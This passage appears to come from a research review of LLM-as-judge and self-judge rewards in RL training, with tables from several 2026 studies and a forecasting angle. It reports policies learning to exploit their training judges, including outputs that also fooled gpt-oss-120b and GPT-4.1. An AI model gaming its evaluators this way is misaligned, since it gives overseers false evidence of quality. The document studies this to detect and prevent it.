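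The judges made different mistakes. Wang took the wrong answers that had come to fool the smallest Qwen2.5 judge and showed them to Llama-3.2-3B, which accepted them about as often as other wrong answers, or less often. A judge from a second model family could therefore help detect exploitation. But when Llama was the training judge, the policy learned to exploit Llama's mistakes instead.

Wang also tested whether exploitation depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the policy's. A judge with 3 billion parameters, paired with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, reached the chosen level of exploitation 3.5 times sooner than a 7-billion-parameter judge paired with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. If the gap determined the speed of exploitation, the first pairing should have taken at least as long, because its judge was about six times the policy's size, compared with about five times in the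 second. Across all 12 pairings, exploitation was less severe when the judge had a higher AUC (a rank correlation of −0.69), and the correlation with the gap in ability was weaker (−0.30). Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

The study is also limited by its use of tiny models, one task, one prompt and two to four runs per pairing. The judges answered immediately, without writing out their reasoning, and training had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Wang decided to analyse held-out accuracy after seeing results. Wang is also the paper's only author, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and drafted the text. But Wang cites a similar overall pattern in Zhou (2026), where Qwen3 models trained by self-play raised their pass rate on the same problems without becoming more accurate.

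### A frozen copy as the judge

The equal-size judge in Wang's experiment was related to the policy but was not a copy of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-judge, a frozen copy of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model being trained. The tasks were to explain why people in videos act as they do, recognize a speaker's sentiment, tell whether a line is funny and respect a user's stated preferences.

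The researchers compared direct self-judging with a method in which the frozen copy tests the answers against evidence in the recording. If a speaker says "Nice job", for example, one test might be whether the tone of voice contradicts the words, which would suggest sarcasm. The answer with the most net support across the tests earns the reward. In separate experiments, the researchers trained models on the test questions themselves, hiding the answers and using majority votes as labels. The table shows changes from the untrained model, in points.

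| Source of the reward | Intentions | Sentiment | Humour | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy judges the answers directly | +2.1 | +2.5 | −2.7 | +2.0 |
| Frozen copy tests the evidence | +3.2 | +6.1 | +6.4 | +30.7 |
| Majority of 4 answers | +0.8 | −1.4 | +2.7 | −8.2 |
| Majority of 16 answers | −1.4 | +4.0 | −3.0 | −26.5 |

Direct self-judging had small, mixed effects. Majority voting gave erratic results, and using more votes made them worse on three of the four tasks, as expected when the most common answer is often wrong.

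With the same frozen weights, testing the evidence worked better than judging answers directly, so a self-judge's usefulness depends partly on the task it is given. On sentiment, testing favoured the correct answer in half the cases where direct judging had preferred a wrong answer. Its verdicts were right 54% of the time with one test and 69% with twelve. The final scores for sentiment and humour come from human labels. The largest gain was on preferences, but it deserves more caution because a model judge scored those answers.

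A forecaster could use similar tests to compare two possible winners of an election. But the method gives a reward of 1 to the best-supported answer and 0 to the others. If the evidence favoured a candidate with a 70% chance of winning, this reward would push the forecaster towards certainty that she would win, as majority voting does.

### When every attempt gets the same score

Under GRPO, the policy learns from a judge only when the judge gives different scores to attempts at the same question. If four forecasts all get 4 out of 5, the average is 4, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The same would happen if all four got a 1, or if the forecasts really were equally good and the judge scored them equally.

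Attempts at the same question get identical rewards more often as the judge's approval rate rises. Suppose a judge approves 99% of answers, as Wang's equal-size judge eventually did, and the reward is 1 for an approved answer and 0 for a rejected one. If the approvals are independent, all eight attempts at a question get the same reward 92% of the time.

One way to avoid ties is to average a judge's possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with grades from 0 to 9. If a judge puts 60% on a grade of 7 and 40% on 8, the answer scores 7.4.

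Finer scores help only if the small differences mean something. When GRPO divides by the spread of scores, as Ong and colleagues do, it magnifies them:

| Four scores | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.89, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 | −0.01, 0, 0, +0.01 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90 | −0.40, 0, 0, +0.40 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

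With division, a score difference of one hundredth affects training as much as a difference of four tenths. If the judge's scores vary by a hundredth at random, this noise changes the policy as much as a real difference would, whereas without division it would have little effect.

Similar forecasts get nearly equal scores even when the judge assigns the event a definite probability. If that probability is 70% and the judge scores forecasts by their expected Brier score, a forecast of 72% scores only 0.0004 worse than a forecast of 70%.

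### Judging against a checklist

In *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a self-judge did nearly as well as much larger judges. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric that listed criteria and the points each was worth. The self-judge, a frozen copy of the policy, decided whether the response met each criterion.

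The method also divides the reward among the tokens of a response, giving larger shares to those that contributed more to the judge's verdict. It estimates each token's contribution using the gradient of the verdict's probability with respect to that token. Ordinary GRPO treats all tokens in a response alike.

| Training judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
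| None (untrained policy) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| Frozen copy of the policy | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 |

Averaged over the four tests, training against the self-judge produced about 94% of the gain from training against the 30-billion-parameter judge. The rubrics help explain why size mattered so little. A small model may fail to identify which symptoms call for emergency care, but if a criterion names them, the model only has to check whether the response mentions them.

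The final tests also used rubrics, but larger models from the Qwen and Mistral families applied them, so the improvement doesn't depend on the self-judge's own opinion. The scores measure how well responses met the criteria and are weaker evidence that the policy became more accurate on matters the criteria don't cover. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with an answer key, GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Their method scored 26.1% and ordinary GRPO scored 24.7%, both close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

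A forecasting rubric could include criteria for whether an answer considers the parliamentary timetable or how often similar votes pass, but before the event nobody could add one that gives the correct probability.

### Training the self-judge on known answers

Another approach is to train the model to judge its own work better. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems and then write a short assessment ending in "correct" or "incorrect". During the last stage of training, a program compared each solution with the known answer, and the model earned a reward if its verdict was right.

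To test these verdicts, the researchers had the model answer each question eight times and rate its own attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under four ways of choosing among the eight attempts.

| Way of choosing | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 52.3 | 82.9 | 24.4 | 20.2 | 34.0 |
| Highest self-rating | 60.9 | 87.2 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
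| Majority vote | 63.1 | 89.4 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 39.1 |
| Majority vote weighted by self-ratings | 65.3 | 90.1 | 30.8 | 29.0 | 40.1 |

Choosing the answer with the highest self-rating beat choosing at random on all five tests, so the ratings contained useful information. But a plain majority vote did better on four of the five. Weighting the votes by the ratings improved on the plain vote by 0.7 to 2.6 points.

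The skill didn't carry over well to science. On GPQA-Diamond, the model's verdicts were right 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. The model tended to reject solutions whose answers differed from its own guess, so it could reject a correct solution because its guess was wrong.

Self-judges can also learn to give nearly everything the same verdict. In a separate experiment on safety, another model supplied the labels, and the policy learned to write safer text. As unsafe examples became rare, the self-judge learned to call nearly everything safe. On a balanced test set, it labelled fewer than 10% of examples unsafe. Training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples fixed this and brought its accuracy to about 86%.

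In the experiment most relevant to forecasting, Tan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to state how likely its solution was to be correct. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. They compared this model with one that was trained only to solve the problems and then asked for its confidence.

| Average over five tests | Trained only to solve | Also trained on confidence |
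|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 79.1% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Brier score of stated confidence | 0.195 | 0.110 |

This time the skill carried over to science much better, with an AUC of 0.76 on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 0.60 for the other model. The two results come from different models and different kinds of verdict, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

All of the mathematics and science experiments used answer keys to determine the final scores. The mathematics rewards also came from known answers, so these models learned to judge themselves from the equivalent of forecasting outcomes. A developer could train a model to judge its own forecasts on resolved questions, then use it to judge its forecasts on open ones. Its judgements might get worse when the subject changes, as the Eternis forecaster's stated confidence did on Al Jazeera's reporting.

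### When the final judge is a model too

When no answer key exists, researchers often use a stronger model for the final test. Liu and colleagues, mostly at Meta, show that this can hide a failure. They treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its grades. They used these judges to train several policies to follow general instructions. One policy was Qwen3-4B, so some of its judges matched it in size and family.

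Some judges gave a grade immediately and others reasoned first. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was a poor guide to what happened in training:

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, immediate grade | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate grade with a rubric | 89.7 | Exploitation again |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 85.1 | Exploitation again |
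| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |

All the policies learned to get nearly perfect grades from their training judges. With judges that graded immediately, gpt-oss-120b's scores eventually fell whatever the judge's size, though larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak. The judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while one with lower agreement seemed to succeed.

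That success was misleading, because a Llama policy trained with the last judge in the table had learned to fool gpt-oss-120b as well. The researchers inspected 100 of its outputs and found this in all of them. The policy also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, so a second strong judge from OpenAI also failed to expose the exploitation.

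Real events are a better final test of forecasts than a judge's grades, because a persuasive explanation might mislead a judge about a candidate's chances but won't change the vote count. If a study trained a forecaster on one model's grades and reported only another model's grades, the same explanation might mislead both models, and the results would not reveal the error.

### Mistakes that a model can't fix

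A model that judges itself may also be least reliable on the questions it answers worst. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this without training any models. They inserted errors into good answers to difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics or logic. Models then tried to repair the answers, with and without a hint about what was wrong.

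Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of repairs by Qwen3-8B in which only one had fixed the error. It preferred the correct repair 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error itself without a hint, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed the hint. Declaring a tie counted as a failure.

When Qwen3-8B compared its own repairs, it preferred the correct one 67.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 80.8% of the time on the same pairs. The stronger judge had almost no advantage on repairs by Gemini 3 Flash, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 54.6% of the time and Flash itself 54.4%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to the small difference in ability between the two models. The two may also make the same mistakes because they belong to the same family, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Another model labeled which repairs were correct, and human annotators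 mostly agreed with its labels.

These results fit the earlier evidence that self-checking helps little when a model lacks the necessary knowledge. Self-judgement may still help on questions the model already handles fairly well.

### From sums to probabilities

More reasoning can turn a poor judge of arithmetic into a good one, because the problem contains everything needed to check the answer. A judge that carefully adds 5, 8 and 28 will get 41. A judge asked in June 2025 who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July could not have settled the question by reasoning. More reasoning might have produced a better probability, but the judge would have had nothing to check it against.

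Wang's link between AUC and exploitation can't be applied directly to forecasts. If half the events in a set each have a 70% chance of happening and the other half each have a 30% chance, a judge that knows these chances exactly has an AUC of only 0.70 against the actual outcomes. In mathematics, a judge with that AUC makes many mistakes and proved easy to exploit, but this forecasting judge's probabilities are all correct, so training on its expected scores would teach the policy the true probabilities.

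AUC can also hide a serious bias. A judge that gave the same events 90% and 50% would rank them in the same order, so its AUC would also be 0.70. Training towards its probabilities would make every forecast 20 percentage points too high. A developer would have to check the two judges' calibration on resolved questions to tell them apart.

In the experiments by Wang and by Liu and colleagues, the judge read the policy's work, which gave the policy a chance to write things that the judge overrated. In forecasting, the judge can guard against such persuasion by giving its own probability before it sees the forecast, and a formula can then compute the forecast's expected score. The policy's wording no longer affects the reward, so the policy can only learn the judge's probability, including any errors in it. But a judge that hasn't read the policy's work also can't correct its arithmetic or use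 evidence that only some attempts mention. If the judge has the same size, training and articles as the policy, its probability may be no better than the average of the policy's own forecasts.

The favourable results depend on checks that are only partly available in forecasting. Rubrics can be used to assess the reasoning, but in the tournament study even scores weighted by past outcomes were only weakly related to the accuracy of individual forecasts. A self-judge can be trained on known answers, but a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" suits a mathematics solution better than a forecast of 70%. The Brier reward that Tan and colleagues used for confidence would suit forecasts, but it requires many resolved questions.

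Exploitation would also be harder to notice. Wang needed only 200 problems to see accuracy fall by 18 percentage points. Suppose a judge assigns an 80% chance to each event in a group where the true chance is 70%, and training moves a forecaster from 70% to 80%. The forecaster's expected Brier score worsens by only 0.01, which takes hundreds of resolved questions to detect. Meanwhile, the scores the judge gives the forecaster would improve throughout training.
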